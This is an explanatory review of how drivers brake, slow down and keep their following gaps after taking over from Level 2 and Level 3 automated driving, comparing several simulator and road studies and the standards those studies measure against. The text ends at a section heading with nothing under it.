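# Braking and slower driving after a takeover from automated driving, and how they vary with road speed

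## What is a takeover, and how is the driving that follows it measured?

A takeover is the change from automated to manual control of a car. The car may prompt it, or the driver may choose to take control. Many takeover experiments have measured little more than how fast the driver responds. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) criticise this in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, because a driver can respond quickly and still drive badly afterwards. In the seconds and minutes after a takeover, people may brake more, press the accelerator less and go slower than they would in ordinary manual driving, and the effect may depend on how fast the road is. Experiments disagree about this, partly because they measure different things and compare them with different standards.

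### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

*J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the vehicle engineers' association SAE International, sets out the usual scale of automation, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Levels 2 and 3, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must be ready to step in.

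With Level 2 automation, the driver must watch the road throughout. The system keeps the car in its lane and controls the distance to the car in front, but it has only a limited ability to detect and respond to anything else, so the driver must do the rest of the driving. The United Nations commission that writes vehicle regulations describes such systems as supporting the driver without replacing them (UNECE, 2024).

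Level 3 automation drives the car completely, but only under set conditions, such as on certain roads or in dense traffic. While those conditions hold, the driver may read or watch a film. When they end, the car issues a takeover request, a signal to resume control, and the driver must respond. A driver is still needed because the standard does not require a Level 3 car to be able to bring itself to a safe stop everywhere. According to iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the ISO edition of the same text, the car may be able to do so in some places, such as beside an empty hard shoulder, but this is guaranteed only from Level 4 upwards.

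Almost all the automated driving that private buyers can get in late 2026 is Level 2. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reports that Mercedes-Benz and BMW have dropped Level 3 for now. China has approved two Level 3 models, but they may drive themselves only on set routes, one at up to 50 km/h and the other at up to 80 km/h, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives China permit to test Level 3 system*.

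An automation level describes the role the driver is supposed to play, which may differ from what the driver actually does. SAE International states explicitly that a driver who neglects to watch the road is still responsible for watching it. A Level 2 driver holding a phone may therefore be no better prepared for a takeover than a Level 3 driver with a book.

### One takeover, step by step

A Level 3 car on a motorway is approaching roadworks that it cannot handle, while its driver reads on the central screen. The car issues a takeover request by sounding a tone and showing a message. If it follows UN Regulation 157, the rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems (reproduced by MarkLines), it also switches off whatever the driver was reading. The time between the takeover request and the point at which the automation can no longer cope is called the time budget. Experimenters set this budget,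 most often between three and nine seconds.

The driver looks up, finds the road and begins to scan it, while moving the hands to the wheel and the feet to the pedals. At the same time, the driver works out what is happening and what to do. In *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019) describe these as visual, physical and cognitive processes that run in parallel. Any of the three can take the longest. Understanding the scene often does, but a driver who is eating may decide on a manoeuvre well before putting the food down.

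A Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it asks the driver to take over, and it may slow down during that time. In one example from iTeh Standards' text, a car that has lost a radar sensor reduces its speed to give the driver time to take back control in an orderly way. Regulation 157 requires that the car be able to stop on its own if the driver doesn't respond.

Then the driver steers, brakes or accelerates, and the automation switches off. The takeover time is the time from the request until the driver has resumed control. According to Gruden and colleagues, the common signs that this has happened are that the driver has turned the wheel by more than two degrees or pressed the brake pedal by more than 10%. Some people press the brake pedal to take control, much as they would tap it to cancel cruise control, so researchers who count brake presses from the first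 instant will include some that have little to do with wanting to slow down.

After the first correction, the driver sees its effect, corrects again, and gradually settles. How long this takes depends on the measure. Gruden and colleagues pooled two simulator experiments on a city road, with four takeovers in each drive, and found that weaving and speed settled within eight to ten seconds. Heart rate and skin conductance, which rise with stress, took longer. In other experiments they review, even the driving took longer to settle. Kim and colleagues asked drivers to say "stable" once they felt fully capable of driving, and the average times in three studies were 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that, for over five minutes, about a quarter of their drivers spent more than ten seconds of each minute out of their lane.

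The figure of eight to ten seconds may not apply to motorways. A driver's speed can also settle without returning to normal, for example at 90 km/h on a road where they usually drive at 105 km/h.

How much slowing a study finds depends partly on its post-takeover period, the stretch of manual driving over which it measures behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver slows steadily from 100 to 80 km/h, returns steadily to 100 over a total of ten seconds, and then holds that speed. The mean speed is 90 km/h over those ten seconds but 99.7 km/h over the first five minutes, so a researcher using the shorter period would report marked slowing, while one using the longer period would report almost none.

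### Who starts it, and what lies ahead

Takeovers differ in who starts them and how urgent they are. In a requested takeover, the car signals the driver to take control. In a driver-initiated takeover, the driver takes control unprompted, perhaps because they distrust the automation, want to take an exit, or see that the car is about to make an error. A takeover is critical if a hazard ahead requires braking or steering, such as a stationary car in the lane. It is non-critical if there is no such hazard and the driver can resume control without hurrying.

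Requested takeovers are not always the urgent ones, as a test drive described in Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* shows. The reviewer was trying a hands-free Level 2 system on a Californian highway when the car failed to detect a vehicle coming up fast in the left lane and began to move into its path. The reviewer grabbed the wheel, making this a critical takeover initiated by the driver. At other times, the system suddenly prompted the reviewer to put their hands on the wheel when little was happening on the road. McDonald and colleagues explain that an emergency may come without a request because a car whose sensors have lost track of the lane markings may be unable to detect the problem.

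Whether a takeover is critical affects how to interpret slower driving afterward. A driver who takes over in front of an obstacle has to slow down or swerve, whatever the automation did beforehand. Slower driving after a non-critical takeover is harder to attribute to a hazard on the road.

A driver can also take back only part of the driving. Under UNECE's rules, a Level 2 system counts as Level 1 while it provides only steering or only speed control. If a driver resumes steering but leaves the cruise control on, the car is still controlling the recorded speed. Researchers studying speed after a takeover therefore have to make sure that the driver was controlling it.

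### The measures

The simplest measure is brake use, which is whether the driver pressed the brake at all, how often, or for what share of the time. Brake force is how hard the driver pressed, measured as the force on the pedal or, more roughly, as how far down the pedal went. Accelerator position usually runs from 0% (foot off) to 100% (floored). The two pedals are best considered together, because a car also slows down when the driver merely lifts off the accelerator. A driver who eases off early may lose as much speed as one who brakes, and measuring only the brake pedal would leave out that slowing.

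Mean speed is the average over the post-takeover period:

mean speed = distance covered ÷ time taken

Speed variability describes how far the speed departs from that average. Researchers usually report it as a standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared difference between each recorded speed and the mean. A driver who spends half the time at 80 km/h and half at 100 km/h has a mean of 90 km/h and a standard deviation of 10 km/h. A high value does not prove unsteady driving, because one smooth, deliberate slowing from 100 to 80 km/h also raises it.

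Maximum deceleration is the steepest loss of speed at any moment. Over a short interval,

deceleration = loss of speed ÷ time in which the car loses it

with speed in metres per second, so that the result comes in metres per second squared (m/s²). It separates a gentle slowing from a panic stop even when both drivers end up at the same speed.

The remaining two measures need a vehicle ahead:

time headway = gap to the vehicle ahead ÷ own speed

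time to collision = gap to the vehicle ahead ÷ closing speed

The closing speed is a car's own speed minus that of the vehicle ahead. Under Regulation 157, as reproduced by Lexploria, a Level 3 car's minimum following distance is its speed multiplied by a minimum time gap.

In an invented example, a driver takes over at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 45 metres behind a lorry doing 25 m/s (90 km/h). The time headway is 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5 seconds. The closing speed is 5 m/s, so the time to collision is 45 ÷ 5 = 9 seconds. The driver brakes steadily and reaches the lorry's speed after 2.5 seconds, a deceleration of 5 ÷ 2.5 = 2 m/s². During braking, the gap shrinks by 6.25 metres to 38.75 metres, so the time headway becomes 38.75 ÷ 25 = 1.55 seconds. The time headway has barely changed, but the time to collision no longer has a finite value because the car has stopped gaining on the lorry.

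Time headway and time to collision can differ sharply for the same manoeuvre. If a driver is 15 metres behind another car and both are travelling at 30 m/s, the headway is an alarming half a second, but there is no time to collision because the gap isn't closing. Headway is the gap divided by the driver's own speed, so it grows whenever the driver slows down and the gap stays the same. A longer headway after a takeover therefore partly reflects the slower speed, and it would be a mistake to count it as separate evidence of care.

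### Slower than what?

Studies can measure whether people drive slower after a takeover against three standards, which are a manual baseline, the speed at which the automation was driving, and the speed limit. A manual baseline is the speed of the same or similar people on a comparable road with no automation beforehand. The table below applies all three standards to an invented drive in which a driver averages 96 km/h after a takeover on a road with a 100 km/h limit.

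| Standard | Its speed | The drive at 96 km/h is |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's own manual baseline | 104 km/h | 8 km/h slower |
| The automation before the request | 90 km/h | 6 km/h faster |
| The speed limit | 100 km/h | 4 km/h slower |

The driving is the same in every row. A driver with a manual baseline of 92 km/h who drove at the same 96 km/h would have sped up relative to that baseline but would still be under the limit.

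The automation's speed is the easiest standard to obtain, because every takeover experiment records it. It is also the least informative about the driver, because it depends on the car's programming. BMW's Level 3 system, on sale from 2024 to mid-2026, worked only in slow traffic on approved stretches of German motorway and at no more than 60 km/h, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. Even a cautious driver who takes over from such a system as the jam clears will almost certainly go faster than it did. The comparison also depends on when the automation's speed is measured. If the car in the table had slowed from 90 to 80 km/h while waiting for a response, the driver's 96 km/h would be 16 km/h above the speed at takeover.

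The speed limit is a useful reference because it is the same for everyone. But many people habitually drive somewhat above or below it, so a driver who keeps to 96 km/h in a 100 km/h zone after a takeover may be driving at their usual speed.

The manual baseline therefore best suits the question of whether a takeover changes how a person drives. It works best with the same people in both conditions, because drivers differ from one another by more than most plausible effects of a takeover. Even then, the automation's speed can affect the result. The driver in the table takes over at 90 km/h and usually drives at 104 km/h. Accelerating gently, at 0.5 m/s², they need nearly eight seconds to reach their usual speed and average 97 km/h over that time. A study that measured only those seconds would record a slowing of 7 km/h, although the driver was only returning to their usual speed.

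The manual drive used as a baseline must match the takeover drive in traffic as well as road. McDonald and colleagues concluded that drivers in a takeover emergency respond much as they do in an emergency during manual driving, but later. If the takeover drive contains a broken-down car and the manual drive has an empty lane, some of the difference in braking will be due to the broken-down car rather than the takeover.

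## Do drivers go slower and brake more than in ordinary manual driving?

Drivers often lose some speed in the first few seconds after a takeover, but it is much less clear whether they then drive slower than they would have without automation. Two experiments compared drivers' speed after a takeover with their speed in a manual drive. In one, mean speeds did not differ significantly, and in the other, top speeds were slightly higher after automation. Most of the evidence for slowing comes from comparing speed after a takeover with the automation's speed before it, or with speed later in the same drive. There is even less evidence on whether drivers brake more.

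### The first few seconds

A driving simulator study in Delft found the largest drop in speed. In *Empirical Longitudinal Driving Behaviour in case of Authority Transitions*, Varotto, Hoogendoorn and colleagues studied adaptive cruise control, which controls a car's speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead but leaves the steering to the driver. The 67 participants drove in light traffic on a virtual two-lane motorway with a limit of 120 km/h. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group drove manually throughout. Another used cruise control set to 120 km/h until a simulated sensor failure switched it off and a message appeared on the screen. The third group could switch the system on and off whenever they liked.

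After the sensor failure, speed fell by a median of 18.18 km/h, and every driver in that group lost speed. But the simulated system caused much of this drop by slowing the car as it disengaged. The timing of the measurement also affects the figure. The researchers compared each driver's speed at the moment of failure with their speed 3.85 seconds later, which was the median time drivers took to press the accelerator. About half the drivers had therefore not yet pressed it.

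The 18 km/h drop is therefore roughly the speed a car loses while its driver reads the message, realises that the cruise control has switched off and finds the pedal. The average deceleration is about 1.3 m/s², which is gentle braking. The drop is poor evidence of the speed drivers chose once they were back in control.

After the failure, time headways grew until they were similar to those in the manual group. The cruise control had been following more closely than drivers did on their own, so the longer gaps look more like a return to normal than extra caution. Drivers who could switch the system on and off at will had about the same average speed and spread of speeds as the manual group. But that comparison mixes periods of cruise control with manual driving, so it can't isolate the moments after a takeover.

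Drivers in the same experiment also slowed down, though by less, when there was no takeover. This suggests that slowing after a takeover may not be due only to the takeover. The drivers were already driving manually when a second message announced that the sensors were working again, which meant they could go back to cruise control. They took a median of 5.80 seconds to do so, and their speed fell by a median of 4.22 km/h in that time, perhaps because they were reading a message and reaching for a button.

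Gruden and colleagues also found a drop in speed in town. Two groups of 30 and 28 drivers repeatedly drove a simulated 13 km route to work, which began on a road with a 50 km/h limit. The car gave drivers five seconds' notice to take over for pedestrian crossings, a complicated junction, a school area or parking at the end. On average over the 704 takeovers, drivers slowed down immediately after taking control and then accelerated until their speed settled.

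Gruden and colleagues think that drivers pressed the brake to take control, slowed a little and then let go. This is consistent with deceleration having settled by about two seconds after the takeover. However, the researchers could calculate a deceleration for only about a tenth of the takeovers, those in which drivers slowed gradually enough. A minority of drivers may therefore account for much of the dip in the average.

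Gruden and colleagues also had no baseline of ordinary manual driving. They compared speeds at successive moments after the takeover. Drivers were slower at two seconds than at ten, but their speed at ten seconds could have been below, at or above their normal speed past a school.

### The reason for taking over

In real traffic, whether the car slows down or speeds up depends largely on why the driver took over. In *Adaptations in driver behaviour characteristics during control transitions*, Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2020) recorded 23 BMW employees driving a BMW 5 Series on the A99 motorway in Munich during peak hours. The car's adaptive cruise control worked at any speed down to a standstill, and the drivers could use it as they wished.

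The drivers each drove 35.5 km and took back control of their speed 326 times in total. They switched the cruise control off 119 times, 100 times with the brake and 19 times with a button. The other 207 times, they pressed the accelerator, which overrides the system until they release it.

Varotto and colleagues compared the ten seconds before each takeover with the ten seconds after it. Speed fell when drivers had switched the cruise control off and rose when they had overridden it. A regression confirmed both changes after controlling for differences between drivers, traffic density and whether the cruise control had come back on.

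Before a typical deactivation, the car was gaining on a slower vehicle. The driver braked, most sharply in the first second, and released the pedal a few seconds later, by which time the gap to the vehicle ahead had shrunk. Before a typical override, the car had been losing a little speed under cruise control, and the driver presumably wanted it back. In most of these cases, then, drivers took over because they already wanted to change speed. Studying only the deactivations would suggest that takeovers make people slow down, while studying only the overrides, which were more common, would suggest the opposite.

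Earlier road tests by Pauwelussen and Minderhoud and by Pauwelussen and Feenstra, summarised by Varotto and colleagues, followed the same pattern. The cruise control in those tests did not work at low speeds. In the ten seconds after drivers switched it off, their mean acceleration was −0.40 m/s², a loss of about 14 km/h over that time, compared with −0.02 m/s² in the ten seconds before. Mean time headway also shrank, from 1.79 to 1.40 seconds, so these drivers ended up slower and closer to the car in front. After an override, mean acceleration rose from −0.03 to 0.10 m/s².

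Many of the takeovers in Munich were brief. Ten seconds after a deactivation, the cruise control was on again in 28.6% of cases. Ten seconds after an override, fewer than half of the drivers still had their foot on the accelerator. Drivers in these brief takeovers were making a short correction, so their speed should not be treated as the start of a longer period of careful or careless manual driving.

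### The same drivers with and without automation

In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, Madigan, Louw and Merat (2018) compared takeovers that drivers started themselves with manual driving. In the University of Leeds simulator, 29 people drove on a three-lane motorway with a limit of 70 mph (113 km/h), once manually and once with Level 2 automation, in varying order. Twelve times in each drive, a vehicle doing 50 mph (80 km/h) moved into the driver's lane about 180 metres ahead. The driver had to overtake it, and in the automated drive had to take control first.

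Mean speed over the 40 seconds after the slower vehicle appeared did not differ significantly between the two drives (p = 0.14). Speed varied much more in the automated drive (p < 0.001), and the extra variability was as large at the twelfth overtake as at the first. Madigan and colleagues suggest that drivers were getting used to how hard they had to press the pedals.

Both results are harder to interpret because the 40-second measurement period began while the automation was still driving. Drivers took about seven seconds to indicate, and the system may have begun to slow for the vehicle ahead in that time. The whole overtaking manoeuvre lasted less than 30 seconds, after which the driver had to switch the automation back on, so the period probably includes automated driving at both ends. This would hide a small change in the drivers' own speed, and the automation may have produced some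 of the extra variability.

The task also gave drivers little reason to slow down, because the overtaking lane was always empty and the researchers had told them to overtake. The experiment is decent evidence that a takeover doesn't make drivers markedly slower while they overtake on a clear motorway. It doesn't show what they do when they take over and stay in their lane.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, tested 17 Volvo employees in a real car on a test track near Gothenburg. The participants followed a robot-controlled lead car. During the automated stretches, a second driver secretly drove from the back seat to simulate a Level 3 traffic-jam system while the participant played a game on a tablet. When the lead car sped up past the system's limit of 70 km/h, the participant's car issued a takeover request, and the participant took control by holding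 down two buttons on the steering wheel. A few seconds later, the lead car changed lanes and revealed cones laid out like roadworks. Each participant had already driven through the cones manually, which served as the baseline.

Drivers reached a higher maximum speed after automation (about 68 km/h) than in the manual pass (65 km/h). Their maximum forward acceleration was also higher, at 1.04 m/s² after 4.5 minutes of automation and 1.17 m/s² after 14 minutes, compared with 0.85 m/s² in the manual pass. Maximum speed was almost the same after both durations of automation.

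These figures do not rule out a brief drop in speed. Speed was nearly constant in the manual pass, but after automation the car seemed to slow a little before it sped up. Pipkorn and colleagues think it may have slowed because drivers needed a moment to find the accelerator. Drivers perhaps then sped up to keep up with the lead car, which they had instructions to follow closely. A driver who falls behind a car doing 70 km/h has to go faster than that to catch up, so a brief loss of speed can lead to a higher maximum a few seconds later.

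One weakness is that the manual baseline always came before the automated drive, so drivers knew the cones better by the time they took over. Some of the extra 3 km/h may reflect that familiarity. The drivers were also following a test vehicle on a closed track with no other traffic.

### Coming out of a traffic jam

When a driver takes over as a jam clears, the relevant measure is how quickly they speed up. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues put 16 people in a simulated motorway jam in which the automation drove at a steady 40 mph (64 km/h). The surrounding traffic dispersed just before the automation ended. Drivers had either 5 or 50 seconds' notice and could not take control before the time was up. Each person experienced both lengths of notice, with and without playing Tetris beforehand as a distraction.

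Over the first 60 seconds of manual driving, mean speed was 60.7 mph (98 km/h) after the short notice and 63.9 mph (103 km/h) after the long notice. In both cases, drivers on average went much faster than the automation had. Mean speed was lower after the short notice because drivers sped up later, but the difference had largely gone by the end of the minute. Playing the game had no measurable effect on speed.

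Pampel and colleagues conclude that longer notice gave drivers time to take in the road and prepare to accelerate. Their experiment shows that short notice makes drivers slower than long notice does. But they had no manual baseline, so they can't show whether either group was slower than manual drivers would have been. Manual drivers leaving the same jam would also need time to get back to motorway speed.

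### Shorter gaps after automated following

Drivers following another vehicle can adjust their gap even when traffic fixes their speed. Two drivers may both average 60 km/h behind the same lorry, one with a gap of one second and the other with a gap of three. A driver could therefore take more risk after a takeover by following more closely, without changing their mean speed.

Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, tested this on a simulated urban road with a limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). They recruited 32 people and analysed data from 28. The drivers first followed a car manually for about five minutes, choosing their own distance. The automation then followed a car at a time gap of either 0.5 or 1.5 seconds until faded road markings triggered a takeover request. After each takeover, the driver followed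 a car manually for several more minutes, with no hazard ahead.

Drivers kept a mean time headway of 3.78 seconds in the manual baseline and 2.7 seconds after automation. At 40 mph, those are gaps of about 68 and 48 metres. Headway fell by 1.25 seconds when the automation had followed at 0.5 seconds, and by 0.9 seconds when it had followed at 1.5 seconds. The reduction was also larger when a car was already in front at takeover. Drivers who had been watching the road reduced their headway by about as much as those who had been doing a task on a screen.

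Even after the automation had followed at half a second, drivers chose gaps several times as long, and most rated the half-second gap as unsafe. Louw and colleagues propose that drivers got used to following closely without anything going wrong, and so came to accept shorter gaps than before. After the 1.5-second gap, drivers who agreed more strongly that automation had changed their driving tended to keep shorter headways (a moderate correlation, r = −0.34). After the 0.5-second gap, there was no significant correlation. Louw and colleagues conclude that drivers' impressions did not match their behaviour, but the support for this is weak because the statement they rated did not specify whether they had moved closer or further back.

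The manual baseline always came first, as it did on the test track in Gothenburg. People may follow more closely as they get used to a simulator, whether or not they have used automation. Getting used to the simulator would not explain the link with the automation's own gap as easily, because the researchers varied the order of the 0.5- and 1.5-second drives.

Research on automated convoys, which Louw and colleagues cite in support, addresses the problem more directly. In one simulator experiment, 19 people drove manually behind a car, then spent 33 km in a convoy that kept a 0.3-second gap at 100 km/h, and then drove manually again. Their mean headway fell from 2.7 seconds before the convoy to 2.1 seconds after it. A comparison group that drove manually throughout did not shorten their gaps, so time at the wheel is unlikely to explain the change.

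### What separates the results

The main results differ in what they measure as well as in what they show:

| Study | Drivers and road | Comparison | Result after takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varotto and colleagues, simulator | 67 in three groups; motorway, 120 km/h limit | Speed when the sensor failed | Median 18.18 km/h slower at 3.85 seconds |
| Varotto and colleagues, Munich | 23; motorway at peak hours | Ten seconds before takeover | Slower after deactivation, faster after accelerator override |
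| Gruden and colleagues | 30 and 28; simulated city road | Successive moments after takeover | Speed dipped, then rose and settled |
| Madigan and colleagues | 29; simulated motorway, 113 km/h limit | Same people driving manually | No significant change in mean speed; more variable speed |
| Pipkorn and colleagues | 17; test track, up to about 70 km/h | Same people driving manually | Maximum speed about 3 km/h higher |
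| Louw and colleagues | 28 analysed; simulated urban road, 64 km/h limit | Same people driving manually | Time headway 2.7 seconds, down from 3.78 |
| Pampel and colleagues | 16; simulated motorway, leaving a jam | 5 versus 50 seconds' notice | Mean speed 98 km/h after short notice, 103 km/h after long |

The reason for the takeover explains the clearest contrast. Drivers in Munich who braked to switch off the cruise control were mostly closing in on a slower vehicle, while those who pressed the accelerator wanted to go faster. In the Leeds overtaking experiment, drivers took over to pass another vehicle. A single figure for speed after a takeover would average over these purposes, so it would depend on the mix of manoeuvres in the sample.

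Traffic also limits what drivers can do. An empty overtaking lane allowed them to keep their speed up, while the car pulling away on the Gothenburg track and the clearing jam encouraged them to accelerate. In the city setting used by Gruden and colleagues, crossings and a school gave drivers good reason to drive slowly whether or not they had just taken over.

How the automation was driving before the takeover also affects the comparison. A car travelling at the 120 km/h limit has more room to slow down than to speed up, while a car in a jam at 64 km/h has more room to speed up. Drivers can also pick up a habit of following closely from an automated system that does so. If the system brakes as it switches off, some of the recorded slowing comes from the system rather than the driver.

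The length of the measured period also accounts for part of the disagreement. Suppose a driver loses 18 km/h in 3.85 seconds, as in the Delft simulator, and regains it at the same rate. Averaged over the 40 seconds that Madigan and colleagues used, this dip would lower mean speed by less than 2 km/h. A real dip on the Leeds motorway could therefore easily have gone unnoticed, even though the study found no significant change in mean speed.

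These differences also make it unwise to compare how much cars slowed on fast and slow roads across the experiments. The motorway with the largest drop in speed was also the one where the car braked by itself.

### How long the slowing lasts

Drivers who slow down seem to recover their speed within seconds. On the simulated city road, this took eight to ten seconds, depending on whether the same speeds were averaged over five-second or two-second windows. The drivers in Munich who braked to switch off their cruise control generally released the brake after a few seconds.

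Drivers took longer to leave the simulated jam. Their speed rose significantly from one five-second interval to the next until 15 to 20 seconds after the takeover. Minimum speeds stayed lower after short notice than after long notice for about 50 seconds. These drivers were accelerating more slowly from a low starting speed, so the result doesn't show that someone who takes over at full motorway speed will be slow for 50 seconds.

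Shorter following gaps last for minutes. Louw and colleagues found reduced headways during steady following, after excluding the initial period in which drivers were still settling behind the car. In the convoy experiment, headways gradually lengthened and returned to their previous level about 10 km after the convoy ended, or about six minutes at 100 km/h.

None of these experiments was well suited to detecting a small reduction in speed that lasts several minutes. Gruden and colleagues measured speed for less than 20 seconds after each takeover. In the Delft simulator, drivers covered only about 500 metres between the sensor failure and the message inviting them to turn the cruise control back on. Drivers in the Louw experiment drove manually for several minutes, but mostly behind another car, which limited their speed. The short dip is fairly well supported, but these experiments could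 easily have missed a lasting reduction if there was one.

### Whether drivers brake more

A car can slow down after a takeover without the driver braking. In the Delft simulator the car slowed on its own, and on the Gothenburg track drivers may have been slow to find the accelerator. To show that drivers brake more than usual after a takeover, researchers would have to record pedal use and compare it with ordinary manual driving. None of the seven experiments in the table reports this comparison for the brake or for how far drivers pressed the accelerator.

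Brake use at the moment of takeover depends on the controls and the manoeuvre. In Munich, drivers used the brake for 84% of deactivations, but the only other way to switch the system off was a button. In the Leeds overtaking experiment, drivers could take control with the wheel, a button or either pedal. Most turned the wheel, which they had to do anyway to change lane, and nobody used the brake. On the Gothenburg track, only the steering-wheel buttons switched the automation off, so drivers didn't need the brake to take over.

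Louw and colleagues asked their drivers whether they had used the accelerator and brakes more than normal when following a vehicle after automation, and most said they had not. Self-reports are weak evidence, but these do not support the idea that drivers generally brake more. The clearest braking in any of the experiments came from the drivers in Munich, who usually had a slower vehicle in front of them.

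## How much of the braking is a response to a hazard ahead?

Most of the braking after a takeover seems to be a response to something on the road. Drivers usually brake when they take over behind a slowing car, but more of them press the accelerator first when the car ahead keeps a steady speed. They also brake harder when they have less time or when a pedestrian is in the way. They often brake harder than necessary, but it is unclear whether the takeover is the reason.

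Many takeover experiments put a stationary obstacle or a braking car in front of the driver to test whether people can cope. The braking measured in these experiments therefore includes both the response to the hazard and any general adjustment to taking over.

### The same takeover with and without a hazard

*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (Peng, Chen and Chen, 2022) compared takeovers behind a car at steady speed with takeovers behind a braking one. In a simulator, 30 people watched videos while their automated car followed another at 80 km/h on a three-lane motorway. When the takeover request sounded, the lead car either kept its speed or began to brake at 2 or 4 m/s². The researchers also varied the time headway (2, 3 or 4 seconds) and the weather (clear, or fog with 140 metres of visibility). Each driver completed all 18 combinations in random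 order, for a total of 540 takeovers.

Peng and colleagues recorded whether drivers first used the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel after pressing a button to switch off the automation. When the lead car kept its speed, drivers used the accelerator first in over half of cases. When the lead car braked, they used the brake first in over 55% of cases and the accelerator in fewer than 30%. Fog made no significant difference, perhaps because drivers could still see the lead car and its brake lights.

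The timing also suggests that drivers were responding to the lead car. They took about 3.1 seconds to press the button that switched off the automation, whatever the lead car was doing. Their first steering or pedal input came an average of 5.3 seconds later if the lead car was steady, and 2.7 seconds later if it was braking hard. They seem to have pressed the button at their own pace and then looked at what was happening.

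Drivers who took over behind a hard-braking car had little choice but to brake. The gap started at about 44 metres, a headway of two seconds. If the automation held 80 km/h for the 3.1 seconds before the driver pressed the button, the gap would have shrunk to about 25 metres, leaving two seconds until a collision. There were 12 collisions in the 360 takeovers behind a braking car.

Some drivers braked even though the car ahead kept a steady speed and nothing on the road required it. They were a minority in every condition, and their share was largest (37%) in fog with a two-second headway. Their braking could be a general adjustment to taking over. But the lead car braked in 12 of the 18 scenarios, so these drivers had good reason to expect it to brake, and some may have braked as a precaution.

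The accelerator presses are also ambiguous. These drivers often waited several seconds before pressing a pedal, so some may have been returning to 80 km/h rather than exceeding it. The first response shows which pedal a driver chose, but not whether they ended up slower than usual.

### Less time to respond

Drivers also brake more when the time budget is shorter. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, Li, Xuan and Li (2023) put 40 drivers in a simulated car travelling at 88 km/h towards a vehicle at an angle across two lanes of a motorway. Drivers had either three or five seconds' notice, in light or dense traffic. They had to steer around the obstacle, return to their lane and switch the automation back on.

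| Time budget and traffic | Mean speed while avoiding the obstacle | Mean speed after returning to the lane |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, light | 65 km/h | 63 km/h |
| 3 seconds, light | 53 km/h | 66 km/h |
| 5 seconds, dense | 53 km/h | 56 km/h |
| 3 seconds, dense | 45 km/h | 54 km/h |

While drivers were avoiding the obstacle, a shorter time budget and denser traffic both lowered their speed and made them brake more often. They pressed the brake 1.1 times per minute in the easiest condition and 3.1 times per minute in the hardest. The ranking of the conditions is probably more reliable than the rates. Manoeuvres in the hardest condition took about ten seconds on average, so 3.1 presses per minute would mean about one press for every two takeovers, which seems too few for cars that had slowed so much.

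When Li and colleagues varied the amount of notice, they also varied how close the obstacle was. At 88 km/h, a car travels about 122 metres in five seconds and about 73 metres in three. A driver who took one second to respond and wanted to stop before the obstacle would need a steady deceleration of 3.1 m/s² with five seconds' notice and 6.1 m/s² with three. Drivers could steer around the obstacle instead, but shorter notice made braking more urgent whether they stopped or steered.

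Once drivers were back in their lane, they hardly braked at all, and the time budget no longer affected their speed, as one would expect if the obstacle had caused the braking. They were still driving well below 88 km/h, but this is not good evidence of lasting caution, because they had only three to seven seconds on average before they handed control back, and the researchers had set the surrounding traffic to 60 km/h.

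McDonald and colleagues reviewed 83 articles on takeovers and also found that drivers with less time choose braking over steering more often and reach higher lateral and longitudinal accelerations. Drivers favour braking more when traffic is dense or there are few ways around the hazard. A non-driving task has a similar effect in several of the studies, possibly because drivers brake to gain time to decide what to do.

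### A pedestrian or a crashed car

The type of hazard can matter more than what the driver was doing before the takeover. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 drivers in a simulator. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there or a stationary or crashed car blocking the left lane. Before each takeover, drivers had no task, held a conversation or did a memory test.

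With no task, mean deceleration was about 3.3 m/s² for the pedestrian and 2.1 m/s² for the crashed car. Drivers also took longer to avoid the pedestrian, about 15 seconds compared with 9 for the car. Neither the conversation nor the memory test significantly changed mean deceleration. Azimi and colleagues suggest that a moving pedestrian is harder to predict, so drivers keep adjusting instead of settling on one manoeuvre.

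The same drivers therefore braked over 50% harder for the pedestrian than for the other hazard, even though the automation and the spoken takeover request were the same. An experiment that used only the pedestrian could easily overstate how much drivers brake after takeovers in general. The simulator recorded the car's motion only once per second, and the researchers smoothed the readings, so the averages are more reliable than any measure of sudden braking.

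### Braking harder than the situation requires

A driver may brake because of a hazard, but the hazard may not explain how hard the driver brakes. Roche, Thüring and Trukenbrod (2020), in *What happens when drivers of automated vehicles take over control in critical brake situations?*, put 42 drivers through nine simulated situations in which the vehicle ahead braked. The situations varied in time headway and in how sharply the vehicles slowed. The drivers had no distracting task and took over very quickly.

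Drivers braked harder as the situations became more critical, so they were sensitive to the hazard. But they braked much harder than the automation did, and some changed lanes, although neither was needed to avoid a collision. Roche and colleagues warn that such strong reactions could destabilise the car or cause a collision with a vehicle behind or in the next lane.

Part of the difference may come from when the braking starts. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, the gentlest steady braking that avoids a collision is

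minimum deceleration = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap)

A car closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle 40 metres ahead needs to brake at 1.25 m/s² to avoid hitting it. If the driver waits one second, the gap shrinks to 30 metres and the required braking rises to 1.7 m/s². After two seconds, it is 2.5 m/s². Automation that brakes immediately can therefore brake more gently than a person who starts later. But the drivers in this experiment reacted quickly, so delay probably explains only part of their extra braking.

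The automation's braking is a useful standard because it was gentler than the drivers' and still enough. But Roche and colleagues' comparison of drivers with the automation doesn't show that taking over made people brake too hard. The same drivers might also have braked hard if they had been driving manually behind the same braking vehicle, since people judge distances and speeds by eye and tend to leave a margin for error.

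### An ordinary emergency response, but later

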